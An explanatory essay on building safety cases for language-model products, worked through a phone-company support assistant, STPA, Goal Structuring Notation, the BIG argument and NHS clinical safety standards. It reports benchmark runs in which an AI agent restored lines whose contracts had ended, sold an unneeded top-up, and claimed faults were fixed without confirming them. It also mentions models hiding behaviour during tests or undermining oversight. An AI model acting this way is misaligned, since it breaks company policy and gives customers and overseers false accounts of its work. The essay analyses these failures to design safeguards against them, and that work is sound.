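# Safety cases for products that combine ordinary code with language-model calls

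## How these products are built and what a safety case is

Many software products now use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, for part of their work and ordinary code for the rest. Support assistants, search tools that cite their sources and coding agents are all built this way. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) surveys these products, which it calls compound AI systems, along four axes: retrieval of documents, agency (the power to take actions), perception of media other than text, and orchestration (the code that coordinates the parts). In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also count hardware and human operators among the parts of a typical AI system.

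A safety case for such a product is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. The new difficulty is that one component is a language model, and nobody can work out from its code how it will behave.

One example is a phone company's support assistant that chats with customers and can look up a line, restore a suspended line, sell a data top-up and send messages. The most similar published example is the telecom part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test in which a language-model agent handles support for a simulated customer. That agent has thirteen tools, a small mock database and a written company policy. The rules below follow that policy.

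### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes that their line is suspended, that they have paid the bill, and that they want the line back on.

Ordinary code first assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model. It joins the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new message. A retrieval step searches the company's documents and adds the passages that match best, perhaps the page on suspended lines. Sending the prompt to the model and receiving its output is a model call. The output may be a message for the customer or a proposal, in an agreed format, to use a tool, for example to look up or restore a line.

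A validator then checks the form of the output, such as whether the tool exists and whether the line number has the right number of digits. A well-formed proposal may still break company policy, so business rules check it against the company's policy and records. Under the τ²-bench policy, the agent may restore a line once the customer has paid all overdue bills, but never if the contract's end date has passed. A rule like this is a gate if it is in ordinary code and can block an action before it happens. If nothing blocks the proposal, the product makes the tool call and the billing system changes. The result goes into the next prompt and the cycle starts again, so a single conversation usually contains many model calls. Some conversations end with a hand-off to a human, which the τ²-bench policy allows only when the request is outside what the agent can do.

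Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, separates proposed calls from executed ones because the difference between proposing an action and carrying it out matters for any later inquiry. Huang also lists what must stay fixed for "the product" to mean one specific thing: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users. That exact combination is a deployment, and changing any part of it may change how the product behaves.

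Not all real products have every part, and they can put the same rule in different places. In τ²-bench, the tool that sends a payment request does not check whether the bill is overdue; the policy text in the prompt instructs the model to check first. The airline part of the benchmark handles flight cancellations the same way. The model may not follow an instruction in the prompt, but if the rule were in the tool's code, every call would have to meet it. A block diagram of the product could easily leave out this difference.

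Products also differ in when the model runs. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes the business logic once, before release, and the code then goes through four stages of validation. The product can then handle transactions without calling the model, although the generated code may still include a few bounded calls. Where this works, most of the safety argument is about ordinary software. The design suits a fixed workflow better than a chat in which a customer may ask for anything. The support assistant calls its model at every turn.

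### What an engineer can specify and inspect

The rule on restoring lines fits in one line of code: refuse if the contract's end date is earlier than today. An engineer can write down beforehand what the rule must do for every possible date, check the code against that description, and test the cases that matter, which are the day before the end date, the day itself and the day after. The same inputs will give the same result next week. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classical safety cases depend on this predictability and on components whose behaviour engineers understand well.

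A model call gives a safety case much less to rely on than ordinary code does. Nobody wrote the code that turns a complaint into a proposal to restore a line. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the model became good at a simple task, typically predicting the next piece of text, and its developers then tested it to find out what else it could do. The input is free text, so there is no list of cases to work through. Products commonly draw the output at random from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can give different answers. Lee and colleagues add that the model often belongs to another company, which may update it without notice.

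Switching off the model's randomness helps with these problems less than one might expect. A repeated prompt should then give the same answer, which is useful for debugging, but that answer may be wrong every time. And a customer who writes "reconnect me" instead of "restore my line" has sent a different prompt, and there is still no specification from which to work out what the model will return.

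The same goes for ordinary code. "Deterministic" means only that the same input always gives the same output. If the engineer mistakenly wrote the rule to refuse contracts ending *today*, it would turn away every paying customer on the last day of their contract. In a current example from the railways, engineers write rules in B, a formal mathematical language, and a program checks the data of the European train control system against them. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a plan to let a language model draft work in this process and lists the risks that would remain. Errors can get through if a rule is wrong or if nobody has yet written the rule that would catch them, so people still have to review the rules.

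Correct rules can also give wrong results when the records are incorrect. Huang distinguishes the contract state that a database returns from the true state of the contract, and the two match only if the records are fresh and available. If an end date is stale, a gate that applies its rule correctly will still restore the wrong line. The argument for ordinary code is therefore only that a competent person can find out whether it is right, given time and a clear statement of what "right" means.

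### Harm, hazard, fault and failure

Safety engineers use four everyday words more narrowly than other people do.

Harm is damage to people or to what they value. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a shorter definition of a hazard from an international standard, "potential source of harm", and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A failure is an event in which a component or the whole product does not do what it should. A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, and it can go unnoticed for years.

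If a restoration rule reads the wrong date field, that error is the fault. The failure occurs when the rule approves a restoration that it should refuse. The product is then in a hazardous state, with a live line that no contract covers, and harm follows if somebody runs up charges on it. This sequence can stop at any point, since the two date fields may happen to agree, or the customer may never use the line. When the output of a model call is plainly wrong, often nobody can identify the fault that produced it.

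Four hazards of the support assistant cover a useful range:

- H1: it restores a line whose contract has ended.
- H2: it sells a top-up that the customer does not need.
- H3: it discloses one customer's data to another.
- H4: it wrongly tells a customer that emergency calls will work.

Recorded runs exist for H1 and H2. Huang examined 456 published τ²-bench telecom runs. In one, the assistant looked up a suspended line and received a record showing that the contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The benchmark's current date was 25 February, but the assistant restored the line after the customer had paid an overdue bill. The run earned full marks because the scoring checked only for the final hand-off to a human. An ended contract appeared in 32 of the runs, and the assistant restored the line in 30 of those. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now almost two years old, so the rate is weak evidence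 about current products. The runs show that the hazard can arise even when the right record is already in the prompt, and that outcome-based scoring can miss it.

In the H2 run, the assistant checked the customer's usage twice, found both times that 8.7 of 15 gigabytes had been used, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold one more gigabyte for two dollars. The sale followed every written rule on top-ups. The assistant had checked the usage first and confirmed the price, and the sale was under the two-gigabyte limit. A rule against selling people what they do not need is harder to turn into code than a comparison of dates, although a rule that required the allowance to be used up first would have stopped this sale.

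H3 can arise even when the model follows its instructions exactly. The τ²-bench policy requires a date of birth when the agent looks up a customer by name, but not when it looks one up by phone number. Anyone who types in a former partner's number could therefore get the address, date of birth and email in that person's profile.

For H4, the company may have no record to check. Whether an emergency call connects can depend on the handset, the country and the networks within reach, as well as the state of the line. The action is also only a sentence in a message. Huang's runs include a similar but less serious problem. Of 181 closing claims that a fault was fixed, 123 were made without a healthy diagnostic result after the assistant's last change.

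Some of these hazards are much more serious than others. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, with some psychological harm. By that standard, H4 is clearly a safety hazard and H3 can become one. H1 and H2 mostly cost people money, so a company could reasonably handle them under consumer protection instead. H1 and H2 are still good tests of an argument because the facts are simple and the recordings are public.

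### The safety case

The safety case comes from British nuclear regulation. Habli and colleagues date its adoption to 1965 and describe it as a response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier Acts, and operators of nuclear sites still hold their licences under it. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that a condition of the licence now requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

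Prescriptive rules require an operator to adopt measures listed by the regulator, whereas a goal-based regime sets an aim and requires the operator to argue that its own measures achieve it. The rationale is that the operator knows the plant best and that detailed rules fall behind the technology. Other British industries adopted the goal-based approach after disasters of their own, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

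Whoever holds the safety duty also owns the safety case. ONR assigns ownership to the company that runs the site, even when suppliers have done much of the work. For the support assistant, the natural owner would be the integrator, the company that builds the product around the model. The model's provider knows far more about how the model was made and how it behaves under test, and the integrator has to argue its case without most of that knowledge.

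Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. They also cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. This is still a concern. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides with one, and it says in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that the purpose is to return to practical documents that operators use to run a plant safely.

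Inside the document there are three kinds of thing. In the terms that Lee and colleagues use, a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Large claims break down into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. A small tree for H1 might look like this:

```
CLAIM 1: The assistant never restores a line whose contract has ended.
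│  Context: the deployment released on 1 March
│
└─ ARGUMENT: Every restoration passes through one rule in ordinary
   │  code, and that rule refuses ended contracts.
   │  Assumption: the recorded end date is the true end date.
   │
   ├─ CLAIM 2: The rule refuses when the recorded end date is past.
   │    └─ EVIDENCE: code review; tests before, on and after the date
   │
   └─ CLAIM 3: The assistant has no other way to restore a line.
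        └─ EVIDENCE: audit of its permissions on the billing system
```

The usual way to draw such a tree is Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance site ASEMS Online, describes it as a way to explain how the available evidence supports a top-level claim. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines the notation in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle, the argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. An oval marked A holds an assumption, which the standard defines as a statement intentionally left without support.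 A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument not yet developed. A tree for the whole assistant would need a branch for each hazard, and an accurate first draft would probably have a diamond under H4.

SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. The drawing lets a critic identify the specific part they dispute. In the tree above, the obvious part to dispute is the assumption, because a single stale record makes Claim 1 false even though Claims 2 and 3 and all of their evidence still hold.

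### Where the argument might rest

That tree relies entirely on ordinary code and includes no claims about the model. This is possible because H1 depends only on a date in a database, which is not true of H2 or H4. People who work on these products disagree about what the argument should rely on in general. Some think safety belongs to the whole system in use, so the argument should begin with a hazard analysis of the product among its customers and staff. Others would rely mainly on the checks around the model, especially gates, because engineers can inspect them. A third group replies that the checks will never cover everything, so somebody must assure the model itself as a component. A fourth would base the case on measurements of the deployed product, repeated after each change.

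Which of these holds up depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is whether anyone can attribute a failure, such as the sale of that unneeded gigabyte, to one component. The second is whether the checks tend to fail when the model does, for example because both rely on the same wrong record. The third is whether good evidence for each part is enough to support a claim about the product.

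## The view that safety belongs to the whole system in use

Safety engineers who argue for analysing the whole system often cite accidents in which no part broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that such accidents become more common as systems contain more software. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The sensors in the lander's legs probably gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software met its requirements as written. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore them.

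Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that a perfectly reliable component can still contribute to an accident. Suppose a customer abroad asks the support assistant whether their restored line will reach the emergency services. The retrieval step returns the page that best matches the question, but that page is about the home network. The model summarises the page correctly, and the validator confirms that the message is well formed. Every part has met its specification, but the customer has a wrong answer about whether they can call for help in an emergency.

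Harm also depends on how a system is used. The sentence "Your line is active again" is harmless to someone who wants to watch videos, but dangerous to someone who takes it to mean that the phone can now call an ambulance. Habli and colleagues, from a safety assurance group at the University of York, apply the same reasoning to a model that could help a non-expert develop a known biological weapon. Harm would also require a person with hostile intentions and access to the materials. They conclude that the model does not produce the harm on its own, and that a safety argument about the model has to include the setting.

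### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions before release. The handbook she and John Thomas published in 2018 describes four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the system as a structure of controllers, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. As they go, they turn their findings into constraints, which state what a part of the system must or must not do.

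A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system are not willing to accept. Two losses are enough for the phone company example: somebody is injured or dies because they could not call for help, and the customer or the company loses money. The analysts then list the system states that could lead to a loss and turn each one into a constraint on the whole system. For example, H1 is the restored line whose contract has ended, so the constraint is that no line may be live without a contract.

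H4 first needs rewording to describe the dangerous state, which is a customer relying on a phone that cannot make emergency calls. So far H4 has been defined as a false statement by the assistant about those calls, but the assistant can cause the dangerous state without saying anything false, for instance by correctly reporting that the line is active.

The second step is to draw a diagram of what controls what. A controller gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on what Leveson calls its process model, a picture of the thing it controls. A human controller's process model is a set of beliefs, and the language model's nearest equivalent is the text in the prompt combined with whatever the model retained from training.

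```
STAFF
  │  policy, documents, permissions
  ▼
ASSISTANT (prompt assembly, retrieval, model call)
  │                                 │
  │ proposed tool call              │ message
  ▼                                 ▼
GATE in ordinary code            CUSTOMER
  │                                 │
  │ permitted call                  │ settings, restarts, calls
  ▼                                 ▼
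BILLING SYSTEM ── activates ──▶  LINE AND HANDSET
```

Feedback travels up the diagram. Tool results and the customer's replies go into the next prompt, and staff see logs and complaints. The customer appears as a controller because nobody else can operate the handset. A proposed tool call must pass a gate, but a message goes straight to the customer. A fuller diagram would also have an arrow from the staff to the billing system, because staff who take over difficult conversations can presumably restore lines from their own screens.

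In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe, checking STPA's four standard possibilities. A message counts as a command here because the customer may act on it.

| The command is unsafe if it is | "Restore this line" | "Emergency calls will work" |
|---|---|---|
| given | The contract has ended (H1) | The phone cannot make the call, or nobody knows whether it can (H4) |
| not given | The customer has paid and stays cut off | The phone does work, and a customer in trouble does not try it |
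| too early, too late or out of order | The product has not yet read the end date | The network has not yet reconnected the line |
| stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable to a one-off command | The customer still relies on the message after a later suspension |

The "not given" row is useful because a gate that refused every restoration would eliminate H1 but leave paying customers without a phone, which could lead to the worse of the two losses.

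The last step is to find the loss scenarios, the ways an unsafe command could come about. For H1, the model may propose the restoration even when given the right record, as it did in most of the relevant runs Huang examined. The product may also read the end date late on the last day of the contract, wait for the customer to pay, and restore the line after midnight. The database may hold an outdated end date. A staff member may take over the conversation and restore the line by hand. The small argument tree for H1 covered only what the assistant could do, so its top claim would remain true in this last case even though the hazard had occurred.

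The scenarios for H4 are more varied. Retrieval may supply a page for the wrong country or handset, as in the example of the customer abroad. If it supplies nothing, the model may produce a plausible answer from its training. The page may be out of date because the network has changed. The customer may also read more into a true message than the company intended.

The analysts can now write constraints for each part of the system:

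| Part | Constraint for H1 | Constraint for H4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Read the end date again just before restoring; refuse if it has passed or is unavailable | Send wording approved by staff whenever a conversation turns to emergency calls |
| Model call | Look up the contract before proposing a restoration | Never promise that an emergency call will connect |
| Retrieval | Supply the current policy on ended contracts | Return a page on emergency calls only if it fits the customer's handset and location |
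| Staff | Keep end dates correct; follow the same rule when restoring by hand | Keep the approved wording up to date; take over if the customer may be in danger |
| Customer | None | Keep another way to call for help until the line is known to work |

For H1, the constraint on code provides most of the protection, provided that staff keep the dates correct, and the company needs nothing from the customer. For H4, no single row is enough. The company can ask customers to keep a second phone nearby but cannot make them. Even the constraint on code depends on recognising that a conversation has turned to emergency calls, which is a judgement about language. Writing a constraint down also does not enforce it, and enforcement is the main concern of people who rely on checks.

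STPA does not estimate how likely any of these scenarios is, and it cannot prove that the list is complete. Its results also depend on what the analysts know. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a coding agent that a leading AI developer uses internally. The researchers found hazardous scenarios that current safety frameworks leave out, although they had to adapt the methods in places. They took each method as far as the available information allowed, then specified what the developer would have to disclose for them to go further. An integrator similarly lacks information, since it can write the model's row in the table without knowing how often the model would break those constraints.

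### The BIG argument

A safety case needs more than a list of constraints. Leveson is a well-known critic of safety cases, partly because she worries that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find the evidence they are looking for. The York group thinks the argument is worth writing as long as it covers the whole system, and Habli and colleagues propose a template for it, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. "Balanced" means that the argument weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy. "Integrated" means that it connects technical claims to social and ethical ones, and "grounded" means that it follows established safety practice, including hazard analysis.

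The template has four linked modules, with the ethical argument at the top. In the part on justice, its central claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected. This claim is also relevant to the phone company. A strict gate on restorations protects the company's revenue, but the burden falls on customers it wrongly refuses, and somebody has to justify that trade-off.

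The system argument below it is that the product is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. It proceeds hazard by hazard and breaks the safety requirements down level by level. The template requires a separate argument about confidence at certain points. One of these arguments is about whether the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, which STPA cannot guarantee.

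Of the two remaining modules, one covers models built or adapted for a particular purpose, and the other covers general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues suggest that retrieval added to a general-purpose model can go in the purpose-specific module. In that module, the integrator would argue that the support assistant's prompt, documents and chosen model together meet the requirements from the system argument. Much of the evidence for the general-purpose module would have to come from the model's provider.

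The system argument can catch hazards that arise when practice departs from written procedure. In intensive care, the written procedure for giving a drug by infusion requires a nurse to have a written prescription first. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may start the drug on the understanding that the prescription will follow. Software that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. A team that had read the procedure but never watched the ward would probably miss this. Experienced staff at the phone company may well depart from its written policy too when a caller is frightened.

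So far BIG is a template with illustrations, drawn from a robot that helps people dress, a drone, a wildfire satellite and a treatment for sepsis, among others. Habli and colleagues do not follow any one product through all four modules. Their main language-model example is a set of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, which is evidence about a model rather than a product. They acknowledge the gap and call urgently for case studies of actual AI systems.

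### Criticism of cases written after development

Habli also co-wrote, with Feakins and others, a more pointed criticism of how AI developers have adopted safety cases. They criticize what they call alignment safety cases, which come from the developers of the most capable models and researchers close to them, including some at the UK AI Security Institute. These cases typically argue, around the time of release, that a finished model lacks some dangerous capability or has sufficient safeguards.

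Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of a case of this kind, which depends on the developer having looked for problems in the finished model and found none. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step among many. Feakins and colleagues would have an AI developer record the equivalent decisions from before training through to the model's retirement. They also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", since splitting up the process this way could hide how one stage affects another.

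Feakins and colleagues also criticise the focus on capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, which one influential framework defines as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a known problem, such as a model trained towards the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm. None of the support assistant's four hazards would come near that threshold, even though H4 could kill one person at a time.

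In the alternative they sketch, each dangerous event has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Some risk will always remain, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

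This is a strong criticism of a company that trains its own model, but it helps an integrator less, because the provider made those decisions before the phone company bought the model. The phone company can still make its own safety decisions early, for example by deciding what the assistant may do to the billing system before anyone writes a prompt. The comparison with aerospace is also inexact. Aircraft engineers understand fairly well why a design decision makes a failure less likely, but the effects of a training decision are much harder to predict. Habli and colleagues accept that designing for safety may be among the hardest aims to achieve with these models. They suggest applying the idea instead to how products use the model, where the integrator has the most control.

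Practice has also begun to change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Its early guidelines cover operational practices and how to investigate incidents, as well as technical safeguards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. The change partly addresses the complaint about timing, but documentation of a training run cannot cover what happens when a phone company connects the model to its billing system.

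### Two safety cases in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already uses a version of the whole-system approach. Since 2009 it has had one clinical safety standard for the manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy it, DCB0160. Both now apply to ambient scribes, which transcribe a consultation and use a language model to draft notes or letters. Some scribes also suggest follow-up actions.

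DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to carry out clinical risk management from design to delivery and to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* lists the two main documents this produces, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask for evidence on errors and omissions, including validation with the kinds of clinician who will use the product. Suppliers seeking a place on the national register must also provide safeguards against misuse and evidence of real-world benefit in the proposed setting.

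The hospital or general practice must produce its own safety case under DCB0160, with its own safety officer, hazard log and monitoring plan. It must check that the supplier has met DCB0129, and under NHS guidance it should not adopt a product that falls short of the standards. It should train its staff and ensure that they review and approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Once the product is in use, the organisation should collect and analyse performance data independently of the manufacturer. These requirements also apply to pilots.

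One of the listed hazards shows why the NHS asks for two cases. The scribe may record a diagnosis as confirmed when the patient mentioned it only hypothetically. The manufacturer can use recorded consultations to measure how often this happens. Only the hospital can find out whether its doctors have time to read the notes properly, how well the product handles local accents, and where a wrong note goes next. The main control is review by a clinician, but NHS England also lists overreliance by users as a risk, which could make that review less reliable.

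NHS bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, which date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a change in the law in July 2025 strengthened the general duty for such standards to "must comply", and another in February 2026 made it possible to extend the duty to IT suppliers. These two standards remain under the older wording for now, but future revisions will probably use the new powers.

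NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a public consultation running from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Eleven focus groups that met in 2025 wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but found that the standards did not adequately cover AI or complex interactions between systems, and that the arrangements for checking compliance were insufficient. In the consultation, NHS England asked whether its implementation guidance should extend to AI, whether the standards should cover integration with other companies' systems, and whether they should address accountability for risks that pass from one system to another. A system-level approach should be good at answering the last two questions. They matter for scribes because a scribe's manufacturer may have bought its model from another company, which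 is a further step away from the hospital.

According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, the medicines regulator confirmed in new 2026 guidance that scribes count as medical devices if their makers intend them to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. In August the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in *AVT* (2026) that the health service's safety investigators were starting an investigation. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027.

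The regime shows that the duty to argue for safety can be split between a product's maker and its user, but it does not ensure that the arguments are good. Suppliers certify themselves for the national register, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so catching a weak safety case depends largely on whether a busy hospital can judge what the supplier has written.

### Where the system ends

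A safety case for a whole system has to define the system. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, describes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) how engineers do this by drawing a boundary. Roughly, the parts the designer controls go inside, and the rest of the world goes outside as the environment. If the boundary is too small, the case misses some risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot control.

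Long argues that it is unclear how to apply such methods to highly capable AI, or whether they work there at all, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these as the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

The support assistant poses a mild form of this difficulty. If the phone company leaves the model outside the boundary, its safety case omits the component most likely to behave unexpectedly. If it puts the model inside, it becomes responsible for a component that another company made and may change. A reasonable compromise is to include one fixed version of the model and record the provider's promises about it as assumptions that a reviewer can question.

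Engineers normally limit a safety case to stated conditions and intended use. They can list road types, speeds and weather for a self-driving car, but they can't list everything customers might type. The company may intend the assistant for questions about phone lines, but a customer may still ask it whether a chest pain is serious. NHS England similarly warns that a user's free-text instructions to an AI scribe may unintentionally take the product beyond its intended purpose.

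How much this matters depends largely on what the product can do. The support assistant can change the company's records only through a short list of tools, so that part of the boundary is clear. The boundary is less clear for its messages, which can affect anything a customer might do after reading them. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection has no such list of tools. It could in principle affect any machine it can reach, and an analyst would have to predict uses of its permissions that the designers never considered. Long's objection therefore seems only to complicate the analysis of a narrow product, but it could leave the safety case for an agent with very broad permissions without a well-defined subject.

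Habli and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are a concern in any setting. They say developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not show these capabilities, then assess the safety risk as soon as they know where the model will be used. This is sensible, but it means that an analysis of the system in use needs evidence about the model that the analysis cannot supply.

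### What the engineer of one part can test

The people who build the components raise a different objection. "The assistant is acceptably safe among its customers" may be the right claim for a company to make, but it gives the engineer who maintains the retrieval step nothing to test.

The usual answer is to trace each requirement from the hazard down to the component. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires and alert a ground station. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the engineers required the alert service to locate an active fire within 200 metres of its true position, inform the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures in the area of interest. Another hazard is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place. The limit for false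 alarms is the existing service's average of 52 a month. An engineer can test a neural network against figures like these once somebody has decided how much of the three hours and of the permitted error to allot to the network.

In their sepsis example, the researchers went as far as changing the model. It had learned from patient data to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and sudden changes in the dose can be dangerous. The researchers counted large changes between consecutive doses in 2,160 cases. Clinicians had made such a change in 3% of them, and the model recommended one in 35%. The researchers then gave the model information about the relative change in dose and retrained it with a penalty for large changes, which reduced its rate to 8%. Measuring a single clinical hazard led to a big improvement, but the new rate is still more than twice the clinicians', and the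 result does not show that patients would do better.

Engineers can derive tests from the support assistant's constraints in the same way. The retrieval engineer can assemble questions about emergency calls, each from a customer with a known handset and location, and count how often the retrieval step returns a page that does not apply to that customer. Whoever maintains the prompt can ask about emergency calls in a thousand ways and count the answers that contain a promise. The objection therefore fails wherever a constraint describes something that an engineer can observe.

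Setting the pass mark is harder. The wildfire and sepsis teams could compare their systems with an existing service or with clinicians. The phone company would need to know how often its human staff give wrong answers about emergency calls, which it may never have measured. It also has fewer ways to respond to a bad result. The sepsis researchers could change how their model learned, but an integrator like the phone company can often only change the prompt, add a check or switch models.

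Component tests will not cover all of H4. Even if retrieval always returns the right page and the model never makes a promise, a customer may still read "your line is active" as an assurance that they can call for help. To find out whether customers read it this way, the company would have to show them the messages and ask what they think their phones can now do.

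## The view that the checks around the model should carry the argument

An integrator that cannot retrain its model can still control what happens to the model's output, and some safety engineers want the safety argument to rest on that control. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) advises treating the model as an untrusted black box. Simpler components that engineers fully understand would check the model's output at runtime and block anything that breaks a rule.

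### An untrusted model behind trusted checks

Bloomfield and Rushby give their reasoning in a longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They call a system assured only if there is good reason to believe it will very rarely do serious harm, for example no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can seldom support such a strong claim, so aircraft software engineers also rely on knowing how their software works, and nobody knows this about a large model.

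Fixing a model after each failure may not help much either. One product might have 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, while another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail badly about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first product's developers have probably seen all their faults and can fix them. The second product's developers have seen about 1% of theirs, and fixing those leaves the failure rate almost unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby take this example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman and expect language models to resemble the second product. The numbers are illustrative, but the example explains why a falling rate of everyday mistakes does not reassure them.

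Bloomfield and Rushby place products on a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car is near the first end because a great deal of traditional engineering surrounds the parts that learn. Systems built for a single purpose, such as logistics, come next, and analysts can work out their hazards from that purpose. Products that are little more than a wrapper around a general-purpose model are further along, and the far end is the model itself with a prompt and perhaps some tools. As the share of AI grows, developers tend to shift from using the AI safely to trying to make the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers should focus on safe use instead, and they call "aligning" opaque models an intractable problem.

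The support assistant's messages belong near the far end of this scale, but its restorations and top-ups belong near the middle because they go through a billing system that engineers understand.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, use a car to illustrate the contrast. A manufacturer can let AI run the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a comfortable distance from other traffic, because a separate collision-avoidance system deals with the danger. That system can work from radar and a few simple rules. If the AI behaves oddly, it will trigger the collision avoidance too often, which makes the car unreliable but not unsafe. Proving that a car is reliable enough takes much less evidence than proving that it is safe enough. Similarly, with a working gate in place, a model that keeps proposing to restore ended contracts will annoy customers and waste staff time without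 causing H1.

Winther and Fredriksen add that a developer who insists on safe AI has to restrict it and so loses some of its value. Their alternative has drawbacks too. For lane-keeping, they suggest a cable under the road that sensors on the car can follow, which would work without AI but only on roads with the cable. They also consider only the control of physical systems, not how people interact with AI, where most of H4 arises.

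A check also needs accurate information about the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace with a self-driving car. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the drone's guard does not depend on AI. The car's guard may have good rules about pedestrians, but it gets their positions from a perception system that uses machine learning. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits them. For H1, the information the guard needs is a row in a database, but for H4 it would have to include what is promised in a sentence and what a particular phone can do.

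### What each design can guarantee

The simplest checks concern form and size. An output schema lists the fields a proposal must contain and their types, and a limit check compares a number with a maximum. Together they guarantee that nothing malformed or oversized gets through. But they would have approved the request for an unneeded gigabyte in H2, because it was well formed and below the two-gigabyte limit.

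A schema can require more than a tool's name and a line number. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It requires each proposal to state its evidence, the checks already made, the authority for the action and a way to recover. A proposal that fails any hard check is ineligible. For example, a proposal might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still fail because it relies on a suspect flow reading. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid actions, so the model has an acceptable option when the evidence is poor. ADMITBench scores proposals offline and does not control a plant, but an integrator could borrow the format. A proposal to restore a line would then have to cite the contract record it relied on, and ordinary code could check the proposal against that record.

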